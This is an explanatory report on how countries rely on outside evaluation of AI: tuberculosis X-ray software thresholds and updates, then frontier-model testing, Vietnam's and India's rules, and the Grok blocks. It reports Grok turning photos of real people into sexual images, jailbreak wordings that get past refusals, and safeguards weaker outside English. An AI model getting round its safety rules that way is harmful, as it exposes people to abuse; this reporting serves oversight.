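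Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whose scores reach the threshold, and specificity is the share of people without it whose scores stay below. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so the programme finds more cases but pays for more tests on people without the disease.

An early comparison of five products in Bangladesh, *Can artificial intelligence (AI) be used to accurately detect tuberculosis (TB)* (2020), measured this trade-off. A programme that wanted to find at least 95% of cases could skip 54% of its laboratory tests with qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, and 41% with the weakest of the five. If it could afford only a quarter of the tests, it would find about 80% of cases with qXR or the Dutch product CAD4TB, and about 69% with two of the others.

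### What WHO recommended

WHO (2021) first recommended such software as an option that screening programmes could use in place of human readers for people aged 15 and older. The recommendation was conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The three evaluations behind the recommendation covered different populations and settings. According to WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale*, their methods differed too much for the results to be combined, so WHO could report only ranges of accuracy.

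The evaluations covered CAD4TB, qXR and the South Korean program INSIGHT CXR, but Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* that the recommendation doesn't specify any product. By May 2024, 16 products were on the market. A ministry could cite WHO's support for this kind of software when buying any of them, even one WHO had never examined.

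WHO narrowed this gap in 2025. It had invited manufacturers to submit their software, and FIND, a diagnostics foundation in Geneva, assessed the products independently. EATG reports that six met WHO's standards. WHO still doesn't recommend the software for children under 15, and anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment.

WHO lets each programme choose its own threshold, but advises calibrating it locally and then monitoring how the scores compare with human readings and laboratory results. Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* lists four ways to choose the threshold: a full research study, repeated review as results come in, adjustment when problems appear, and "set and forget".

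### One threshold, different countries

Qin and colleagues tested 12 products on X-rays from South Africa's national tuberculosis survey. The X-rays came from 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without. The manufacturers had no access to the images beforehand, apart from four files for checking that the software ran.

In an earlier evaluation, version 7 of CAD4TB reached 90% sensitivity at a threshold of 50. In the South African sample, it found only 64% of cases at that threshold, and Qin and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 3 to reach 90%. Thresholds that had given more than 95% sensitivity in another evaluation, of mostly elderly people, gave 83% for qXR, 66% for CAD4TB and 76% for InferRead, a Chinese product. A health ministry that copied any of these thresholds from a published paper would have missed many more patients than it expected.

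The South African figures aren't a precise guide to the general population either. The sample left out people who had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, some of whom may have had tuberculosis, so Qin and colleagues think their estimates are probably too high.

Local origin did not guarantee accuracy. Of the two products from South African companies, Nexus, which was built on a Google research model, was one of the two best, and RADIFY was one of the two worst. At the threshold that brought its sensitivity closest to 90%, RADIFY flagged about two-thirds of the people without tuberculosis. Three companies declined Qin and colleagues' invitation to take part, so even an independent comparison may leave out products that a ministry is considering.

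### How a programme in Manila chose its threshold

Médecins Sans Frontières screens people for tuberculosis from a truck in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adjusted the threshold of the X-ray software CAD4TB without a full research study.

Before using the software, the team ran it on 641 X-rays that radiologists had already read. The radiologists had sent 224 of the people X-rayed, or 35%, for a laboratory test. The software's 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27 would have led to about as many tests. The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases.

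The team also calculated what share of people the software could flag without exceeding the laboratory's capacity. The truck screened up to 87 people a day and the laboratory could take 30 samples a day from people the software had flagged, so the limit was also about 35%. After two weeks the software was flagging 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28.

Eight months later, the team had enough results to assess accuracy. Only 1.5% of samples from people scoring 28 to 31 were positive, compared with 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35. Raising the threshold to 32 would have avoided 402 tests and missed seven of the 340 cases in those results, so they raised it again. In the programme's first year with the software, the team screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases.

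This method is easy to copy, but matching the radiologists' referral rate doesn't show that the software picks the right people. The team could check that only for people who gave a sample, and few people with low scores did.

### What the threshold does to 10,000 people

In Uganda, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues set up tents near clinics, markets and transport hubs around Kampala and screened 52,835 people with portable X-ray machines and qXR version 3.2 (*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, 2025). For most of the study, they asked for sputum from anyone who scored 0.1 or more, far below the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5.

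Of every 10,000 people screened, 538 scored 0.5 or more, 1,156 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and 8,306 scored below 0.1. Laboratory tests were positive for 12.4% of the highest group and 1.2% of the middle group. Nobody tested the lowest group, but Sung and colleagues assumed a rate of 0.1%, based partly on another Ugandan study. If everyone who qualifies for a test provides a usable sample, the expected numbers of cases are

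$$538\times 0.124\approx 67,\qquad 1{,}156\times 0.012\approx 14,\qquad 8{,}306\times 0.001\approx 8.$$

At the manufacturer's threshold, the programme finds the first 67 cases and misses the other 22. At 0.1 it misses only the last eight.

The Manila figures come from results for 2,238 people with scores of 28 or more, which the team reviewed before raising the threshold to 32. Carnimeo and colleagues don't say how many people were screened to find them, but the software flagged 32.6% of the 7,994 people screened over the whole period with a threshold of 28. At that rate, about 6,900 people would have been screened to find the 2,238. The table scales both programmes to 10,000 people.

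| Programme and threshold | Tests ordered | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, manufacturer's (0.5) | 538 | 67 | 22 |
| Uganda, local (0.1) | 1,694 | 81 | 8 |
| Manila, manufacturer's (60) | 937 | 367 | at least 128 |
| Manila, local (32) | 2,670 | 485 | at least 10 |

The count of missed cases in Manila is a minimum because it leaves out people who scored below 28. Clinicians could still send someone with symptoms for a test, so the programme wouldn't have lost all of these patients. Carnimeo and colleagues' table shows a loss of 88 of 340 cases, or 26%, at the manufacturer's threshold. The 15.5% given in their discussion covers only the cases lost between thresholds of 50 and 60.

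The lower threshold is much better value in Manila, where it takes about 15 extra tests to find each extra case, compared with about 83 in Uganda. At an assumed $15 per test, including labour, each extra case costs about $220 in Manila and $1,250 in Uganda. A programme in Kampala might reasonably decide to spend that money on screening more people at a higher threshold. A device regulator couldn't make that choice for the programme, because it depends on the budget as well as the software.

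The Ugandan result also depends heavily on how many of the untested people had tuberculosis. If 0.3% of those scoring below 0.1 had it, rather than 0.1%, the programme would miss 25 cases at the lower threshold instead of eight. Sung and colleagues' estimate of sensitivity at that threshold falls from 89.9% to 74.5% under the same change.

### Age, HIV and past tuberculosis

A single threshold also works less well for some groups within a country than for others. Tuberculosis often scars the lungs, and software can mistake old scars for active disease. Among people in South Africa without active tuberculosis, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 correctly cleared 87% of those who had never had the disease, but only 37% of those who had. When Qin and colleagues set a higher threshold for former patients, one that found 90% of cases, qXR still flagged two-thirds of those who didn't have the disease.

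Age has a similar effect. In Uganda, tuberculosis was about equally common in people under and over 40, but the older group was almost three times as likely to score 0.1 or more. Sex mattered too, because men had the disease about four times as often as women. A man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had the same chance of a positive test, roughly 2%, as a woman of 40 or over with a score of 0.89.

Sung and colleagues tested a separate threshold for each combination of age group and sex. This raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% without lowering specificity. The gain is small, but using these thresholds takes little extra work because a programme already records age and sex.

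The evidence on HIV is weaker. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), notes that tuberculosis can be harder to see on the X-rays of some people with HIV, which makes missed cases more likely. Most products in the South African comparison were less accurate for people with HIV, but the differences could have been due to chance. The sample included only 142 people known to have HIV, so the lack of a clear difference offers little reassurance in a country where many patients have both diseases.

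### When an update changes the scale

A new version of the software can make a carefully chosen threshold wrong overnight. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of CAD4TB on the same 9,912 X-rays from rural South Africa. The versions were about equally good at separating sick people from healthy ones, but they used the 100-point scale differently. At a threshold of 40, the results were:

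| CAD4TB version | People sent for a test | Confirmed cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 45.9% | 11.1% |
| 7 | 10.3% | 33.3% |

A clinic that moved from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold would have missed three times as many cases. It might have welcomed the change at first, because the laboratory would have had far less work.

The error can also go the other way. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) used 2,708 X-rays from screening in Ho Chi Minh City, including 280 from people with a positive laboratory test. At the old threshold of 0.217, the new version found 17 more cases than the old one but required 570 more tests. When Codlin and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.480, the new version found exactly as many cases as the old one, with about 4% more tests.

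Manufacturers generally don't tell users what has changed between versions, and Fehr and colleagues report that companies treat this information as proprietary. Users therefore can't tell whether an update makes the program faster or changes how it scores X-rays. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose such changes and explain how to adjust for them. A country without a regulator could put the same requirement in its purchase contract, along with the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

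### Qure.ai: approved in Europe first

Qure.ai, a Mumbai company, developed qXR, the program used in Uganda, but got its main approvals abroad. It obtained the European CE mark for qXR in 2018, before India regulated medical software of this kind. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a different Qure.ai product, which reads head scans. WHO issued its recommendation on tuberculosis software in 2021. Later that year the FDA cleared a version of qXR that checks the position of breathing tubes, but neither FDA clearance covered tuberculosis.

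India's regulator therefore had no part in the approval that first opened foreign markets to qXR, and it's unclear how closely the regulator has examined the tuberculosis function since. With the 737 MAX, by contrast, importing countries relied on the authority in the manufacturer's home country. A health ministry buying qXR has better evidence from independent researchers in Bangladesh, South Africa and Uganda than from Qure.ai's home regulator.

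Not all the research is independent. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Artificial Intelligence-based Chest X-Ray Screening* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) examines the software's use among tribal communities in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh. The research team included several Qure.ai employees and the state's tuberculosis officer. Such a study can still be sound, but a ministry in another country should give it less weight than one in which the company had no role.

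### What a small programme can test for itself

A programme with a few hundred stored X-rays can choose a starting threshold the way the Manila team did. The calculation needs only a spreadsheet, but running the screening costs more. The team bought two extra Xpert machines and hired technicians to keep up with the samples. The software can offset part of this cost by avoiding unnecessary tests. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review, cites a study in a Karachi clinic where the software cut costs by 19–37%.

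Measuring sensitivity properly is much more expensive. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a programme needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.90\times 0.10}{0.05^2}\approx 138$$

confirmed cases. It has to test people whatever their score, or it will overlook the cases that the software missed. With about 89 cases per 10,000 people, as in Uganda, that means roughly 15,500 laboratory tests, or about $230,000 at the assumed price of $15 each. In Manila, where tuberculosis is far more common, about 2,800 tests would be enough, at a cost of $42,000.

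A cheaper but partial check is to test a random sample of people with low scores. Testing 1,000 of them would cost $15,000. If all were negative, the true rate in that group would probably be below 0.3%, which would remove much of the uncertainty in the Ugandan estimate. But if the true rate were 0.1%, the programme would have only about a 37% chance of finding no cases, and even one case would leave the estimate unsettled.

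Once a programme has X-rays with laboratory results, it can test each new software version on the same set. Even a small set would reveal a change as large as the one between versions 6 and 7 of CAD4TB, but it would give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Fehr and colleagues had 99 confirmed cases, and their estimate of 80% had a range of 71% to 87%. The programme also needs to add new images from time to time, as clinics change their X-ray machines and the patients change.

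CAD4TB alone gets a new version every year, so a small office would struggle to repeat even this modest check for several products. Reliable figures for people with HIV would require far more cases than most programmes can collect. Qin and colleagues propose a shared international centre that would test new products and versions as they appear. If manufacturers submitted their software, the centre could do much of this work once for many countries, but each programme would still have to choose its own threshold.

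## Frontier AI models in countries that cannot test them

A tuberculosis programme can test its X-ray software because the software does one job and a laboratory can check the answers. A frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may do jobs as different as writing code and advising patients. No set of stored cases covers everything people will ask it to do. Few governments employ anyone who could test such a model, and usually nobody asks them to test it.

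### Four routes into a country

The simplest way to use a frontier model is through a website or app. A student in Kampala opens an account and types a question, which goes to a data centre abroad, and the answer comes back. Businesses more often use a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to the model. A local company can also build a product on that interface and sell it under its own name, so customers may not know which model they are using. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run a copy.

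| Route | Whom the government can reach | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Website or app | Internet providers, and the developer if it has a local office or registration | Block the service or demand changes |
| Programming interface | Local businesses that use it | Limit what they use it for |
| Local product | The company that sells it | Inspect the product and apply the rules for banks, schools or hospitals |
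| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs a copy, if the authorities can find them | Punish misuse, but not recall the copies |

None of these routes normally includes a safety approval. Indonesia goes further than most countries by requiring online services to register with its communications ministry. According to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026), the ministry sent 61 warning letters to operators that hadn't registered, and most of them, including OpenAI, then did so. Registration gives the ministry a contact for when something goes wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

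As with diagnostic software, the developer can also change the model at any time, so a local company that tested its product in March may be selling something different in April.

### Who tests a model before release

Developers do most of the testing themselves and usually publish some results in a document called a system card when they release a model. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test some models before release, by agreement with the developer. This resembles self-certification for cars, except that no authority can order a worldwide recall.

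Two governments have had regular early access to American models. The United States tests them through a small centre in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about their independence.

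In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A month later it still hadn't published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration then declined to hand over key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit group that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

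A foreign ministry therefore can't find out what the Americans test for, let alone what they found. Even with the full results, it would have answers to only some of its questions. A test of hacking skill doesn't measure whether a chatbot will produce sexual images of real people, the problem Indonesia and Malaysia faced in January.

The UK's AI Security Institute has typically tested models before their public release, but its access depends on American consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports, citing *Politico*, that the White House asked the two companies not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which they launched on 22 September, with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to the institute for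 the second time in a month.

If Britain has to wait, despite being a close ally with one of the best-known testing teams in the world, a country with no testing team has little chance of early access. It can open an ordinary account after the model is released, but outside testers learn much more if the developer lets them try a version without the usual filters or tells them how the safeguards work.

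The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that Americans shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". People in countries that import AI models have to rely on that faith even more, because they can't vote out the government that runs the tests or sue to obtain its files.

### India: guidelines and a safety institute

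In March 2024, India's IT ministry told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors objected.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the ministry published in November 2025, take the opposite approach. They recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI statute, and they propose a national database of AI incidents. They rely on the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners, for technical advice and testing. Only a law could give the institute the power to demand a model from its developer or keep one off the market.

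India treats vehicles very differently. A committee rewrites UN standards, and an Indian agency tests the car. Frontier models have no agreed international standard for a committee to copy.

India has asked developers for information instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at India's AI summit on 19 February 2026, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen also signed. The first commitment is to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that companies can still choose their own tools and evaluation methods. Usage figures could show the government that farmers rely on a chatbot for advice about pesticides, for instance, but someone would still have to check the advice. And if each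 company chooses its own test, officials can't compare the results.

India's most urgent request in 2026 was access to the models themselves. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) argued for a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States. By June the two governments were discussing access, and India wanted assurances against sudden disruption. Jacob Helberg, a US official, described a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models (*US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*, Open Magazine).

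India mainly wanted to use these models to protect its own software, which is different from examining whether the models are safe. Gupta (2026) reports in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* that when the United States restricted access to the later Mythos 5, the IT ministry began testing critical code with other frontier models and sped up work on Indian ones. This work could still build useful expertise, because engineers who spend months using a model to look for software flaws will learn a good deal about what an attacker could do with it.

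### Vietnam: a law that examines uses

Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed general AI laws in late 2025. Under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), owners of AI systems classify the risk themselves. They need an audit only if they want a system included on a government list of trusted high-risk systems. The audit covers the training data and checks for banned functions, such as manipulating people's behaviour. The law has no provision on foreign certificates.

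Vietnam's artificial intelligence law, in force since 1 March 2026, covers both Vietnamese organisations and foreign ones active in the country, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news portal. A provider must classify its system as high, medium or low risk before putting it into service, and must notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment if the system changes significantly.

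In Vietnam, a registered or recognised outside body must assess some high-risk systems, while providers can assess the rest themselves. The prime minister's list specifies which systems count as high-risk and which route each one follows. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 entries, 31 of them in transport. The two healthcare entries cover surgical robots and similar machines, so software that reads chest X-rays doesn't appear to be on the list, although other medical rules may apply to it.

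Every entry describes a use. A decree implementing Vietnam's AI law exempts AI models from classification unless they are components of a specific system (Nam Dương, *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*). So a developer can publish a model's weights without any Vietnamese assessment, however capable the model is.

Suppose a start-up in Hanoi builds a homework tutor on an American model and lets it draw on the open web. The tutor would probably be high-risk, because Vietnam's list of high-risk systems includes those that give learners automated study material from uncontrolled sources. The start-up counts as the provider because it sells the tutor under its own name, so it must get the tutor assessed. But it can't inspect the American model. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) explains that the classification file need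 only contain information within the provider's lawful access and control, and that providers generally don't have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data. The file could therefore include very little about the American model, even if it describes the tutor in detail.

An assessor could still learn something useful by trying the tutor on Vietnamese homework questions. But neither the tutor's file nor a homework test would show whether the underlying model could help someone break into a power company's network.

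The law barely covers foreign certificates. Under one article, the state encourages international cooperation on recognising assessment results, but the article doesn't oblige Vietnam to accept a foreign certificate or set out how to judge one. The decree accepts equivalent international standards for technical documents, so a foreign company can reuse some of its paperwork. A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a contact point in Vietnam, and a local office or representative if outside certification is compulsory. Tilleke & Gibbins note that it's unclear how this applies to services offered from abroad.

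Much of the regulatory system was not yet in place in mid-2026. Notification is a self-declaration for which an online portal automatically issues an identification code, but the portal hadn't opened by June. In May, VCI Legal's *Vietnam’s New AI Decree 142* (2026) warned that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to assess conformity. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives March 2027 as the general compliance deadline, and September 2027 for existing systems in healthcare, education and finance.

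The powers that apply after something goes wrong may prove more useful. Providers must report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours, as must deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. The authorities can order a system to be suspended, recalled or reassessed. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then seek the money from the provider or developer. Dubai has a similar rule for robotaxis.

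### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In January 2026, two governments stopped Grok within days, without an AI law. Grok is a widely used chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Users were asking it to turn photographs of real people into sexual images, and it often did.

Indonesia's communications ministry suspended access to Grok on 10 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* identifies the legal basis as Article 9 of a 2020 regulation on private operators of electronic systems, which requires them to keep prohibited content off their services. The ministry was experienced in enforcing content rules, having blocked more than 2.7 million items in 2025, about three-quarters of them related to online gambling.

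The ministry demanded an explanation from X. An official, Alexander Sabar, cited initial findings that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic content based on photographs of Indonesian residents (Michigan Public, 2026). This came closer to examining the product than anything else in the episode, but the ministry doesn't seem to have published how it reached those findings.

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January requiring effective technical safeguards and moderation. It relied on Malaysian law, including Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, which covers obscene and offensive content online. According to SoyaCincau's *MCMC* (2026), X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied mainly on users reporting bad images. The MCMC answered that this didn't address risks from the tool's design, and it restricted access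 to the tool on 11 January.

That was a good argument, and it needed no knowledge of how the model works. By the time a user reports an image, the image already exists and others may have copied it. The process took eight days from the first notice.

Malaysia lifted its restriction on Grok after nearly two weeks. X confirmed at a meeting that it had put the necessary measures in place, and the MCMC restored access subject to continued monitoring, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that the regulator had also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings.

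Indonesia followed on 1 February, restoring access to Grok after 22 days. X had sent a letter with what Sabar called "concrete plans to improve its services and prevent misuse" (ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*). The ministry made access conditional on X keeping its promises and said it would continue to verify the new measures.

In both countries, the published reasons for restoring access rely on the company's assurances. Either regulator could have checked these with an ordinary account by submitting photographs of consenting adult volunteers with 300 differently worded requests. If the system refused all 300, the $3/n$ rule that applies to a robotaxi's clean record would put the failure rate for such requests below about 1%. That would be useful evidence, but a 1% failure rate would still produce 10,000 images if users made a million such requests.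 Users also share wordings that get past refusals, so staff would have to repeat the test with new ones.

The blocks worked because the harm was visible and xAI ran the service. If someone uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, no image appears on a social network for a ministry to find. If people had run an image model on their own computers from downloaded weights, there would have been no company to summon and no single website to block.

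### Testing safeguards in ten languages

Indonesia and Malaysia imposed their blocks in response to harm. India's guidelines also depend mostly on spotting problems after release, while Vietnam's law provides for review of particular uses before they begin, largely through documents. An international network of government AI institutes has instead put questions to the models directly.

Developers do much of their safety training and testing in English. In *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information warns that this may leave gaps in other languages. A model that refuses to explain how to commit a crime when asked in English might explain it in Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes wanted to find out whether test results change with the language, according to its *Improving Methodologies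 for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the joint testing. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. They tested models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety rules.

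The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the safeguards of two models with downloadable weights tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, though the gap varied with the language and the type of harm. Teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to the two models. A separate AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed the answers.

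The AI judge's reliability also varied. This matters to any government that hopes to automate its tests, because the judge may be least reliable in the languages where the model is least safe. Translation caused problems too, since a literal translation of an English prompt may sound odd or refer to something that doesn't exist locally.

Small differences between languages mean little. If the prompts were spread evenly over nine translated languages and five types of harm, each combination had about 130. Suppose a model answered acceptably 90% of the time. The margin of error for one combination would then be

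$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{130}}\approx 5\text{ percentage points.}$$

The exercise could reveal a serious weakness in Kiswahili answers about violent crime, but it could not reliably detect a drop from 90% to 87%. Both models are also long out of date. Although the results are good evidence that English tests aren't enough, they are weak evidence of how a model released this autumn behaves in Malay.

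Kenya's part in the work is encouraging for countries without their own testing teams. Kiswahili speakers can judge whether an answer would help a local criminal, just as local police can tell whether a driverless car understands local junctions. India isn't among the listed participants, although tens of millions of Indians speak Telugu.

Repeating the test would take fairly little work. If the network shared its prompts, a ministry in Tanzania could give the roughly 650 Kiswahili ones to a new model through an ordinary account. One person could read the answers in about 22 hours, at two minutes each.

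## Whether reliance could work for frontier AI

A ministry can repeat a Kiswahili safety test through an ordinary account, but that won't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing for that takes biologists, secure facilities and a version of the model without its usual filters. A country that lacks these has to use another examiner's findings, as it does with airliners, or go without the assessment.

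Importing countries currently have almost no examiner to rely on. American testing is voluntary and mostly secret, and Britain's early access to models depends on American consent. Several proposals would give these countries a better option.

### Certifying states instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or models. The organization would judge whether a government has adopted agreed minimum rules for AI and can enforce them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN body, already audits countries' oversight of aviation in a similar way.

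In one version, a certified government would license large data centres, companies that train models above a certain size, and the models themselves. A developer would have to describe its data, hardware and training method to its home regulator before it began training. Data centres couldn't rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Participating countries would enforce certification through trade by refusing products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold advanced chips. The organisation could make these trade rules a condition of certification, so that a government that stopped enforcing them would lose its certificate. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

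A country with no laboratory would get a list of governments whose oversight meets the standard, much like WHO's grades for health regulators. The country could also ask the organisation to monitor AI companies on its territory, while keeping the power to punish them. That would help Kenya supervise a developer in Nairobi. But most of the models Kenyans use come from abroad, and the organisation would normally leave it to home governments to monitor those developers.

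The aviation comparison also has a weakness. The FAA checks whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can bar their airlines if they don't. This works because airlines want to fly to the United States. With AI, importing countries would have to pressure the supplier. If the United States kept its voluntary testing and failed the standard, Kenya would have to give up American AI to enforce the rule. Kenya couldn't credibly threaten to do that, though the European Union might. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and importers could join once the large markets had pressured suppliers to comply, but three years later no such organisation exists.

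### European assessors and shared safety cases

The EU's AI Act has a narrower form of recognition. *Article 39*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, allows assessment bodies in a foreign country to do the work of the EU's own approved assessors if the Union has an agreement with that country. The foreign bodies must meet the same requirements as the EU's assessors or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39* links this to the Union's commitments under world trade rules.

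The article helps exporters more than importers. It could let a Kenyan laboratory assess a product for sale in Europe, but it wouldn't help Kenya judge a European product. It also belongs to the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while general-purpose models have a separate chapter. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the procedure assigned to a system affects the skills its assessor needs. A laboratory qualified for one kind of system may therefore lack the skills for another. Still, a laboratory that won European authorisation would have paying customers and an outside check on its competence, and its staff could later advise their own government.

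Governments could also share safety cases. A developer would write one for its model, and authorities in many countries would read it. The 1958 vehicle agreement already gives parties a right to see the file of the authority that granted an approval. With a similar right for AI, a small office could look for gaps that matter locally, such as missing tests in its country's languages.

Reliance is difficult for frontier AI because nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for the most capable models. On 29 November 2026, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that no known method makes a model behave consistently as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Burnham read from the letter at a parliamentary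 committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Sharing a weak safety argument among forty ministries would not make it stronger, though one of them may notice where it is weak.

### The plans of November 2026

Also on 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines American legislation that would require testing of frontier models. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies, or testers they license, would look for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release or stop a company from training or using a dangerous model internally. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of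 an employee.

Such a law would create an American approval that other countries could rely on. Those countries would still have to deal with bad medical advice and sexual images of real people themselves, since Amodei's list of dangers doesn't include them. The law may also be years away. Steven Cohen, a professor at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation.

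Embedded evaluators could help sooner, because Anthropic has already begun working with some. A group of importing countries could ask to place an evaluator at Anthropic, at the cost of one or two salaries, but the company would have no duty to agree.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

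$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a perfect predictor scores 1. The figure is easy to publish, but it can be used to compare models only if they predict the same text, split into pieces in a comparable way. A lower perplexity shows that a model is more capable but doesn't show that it is safe.

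*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the plan doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Until somebody fills those gaps, a country with no laboratory can rely only on a stated limit and a promise to keep to it.

Burnham's own plan, the Manchester Compact, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Britain wants to pursue the plan through the G20 group of large economies, which it chairs in 2027. India and Indonesia are G20 members, but Vietnam isn't. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs both the United States and China.

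### A version that keeps changing

Any of these schemes would have to meet the five conditions that make a foreign approval good evidence. A certificate has to match the product in use, but a frontier model can change before an examiner finishes a report. The developer can replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation or loosen a filter. Even an unchanged model can behave differently once a customer connects it to email or a payment system.

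For important uses, a government can ask for a version that doesn't change. Developers commonly offer dated versions through their programming interfaces, so a hospital could keep using one until somebody had tested its successor. This only delays the problem, because developers eventually retire old versions. Users of an ordinary app also usually can't choose which version they get.

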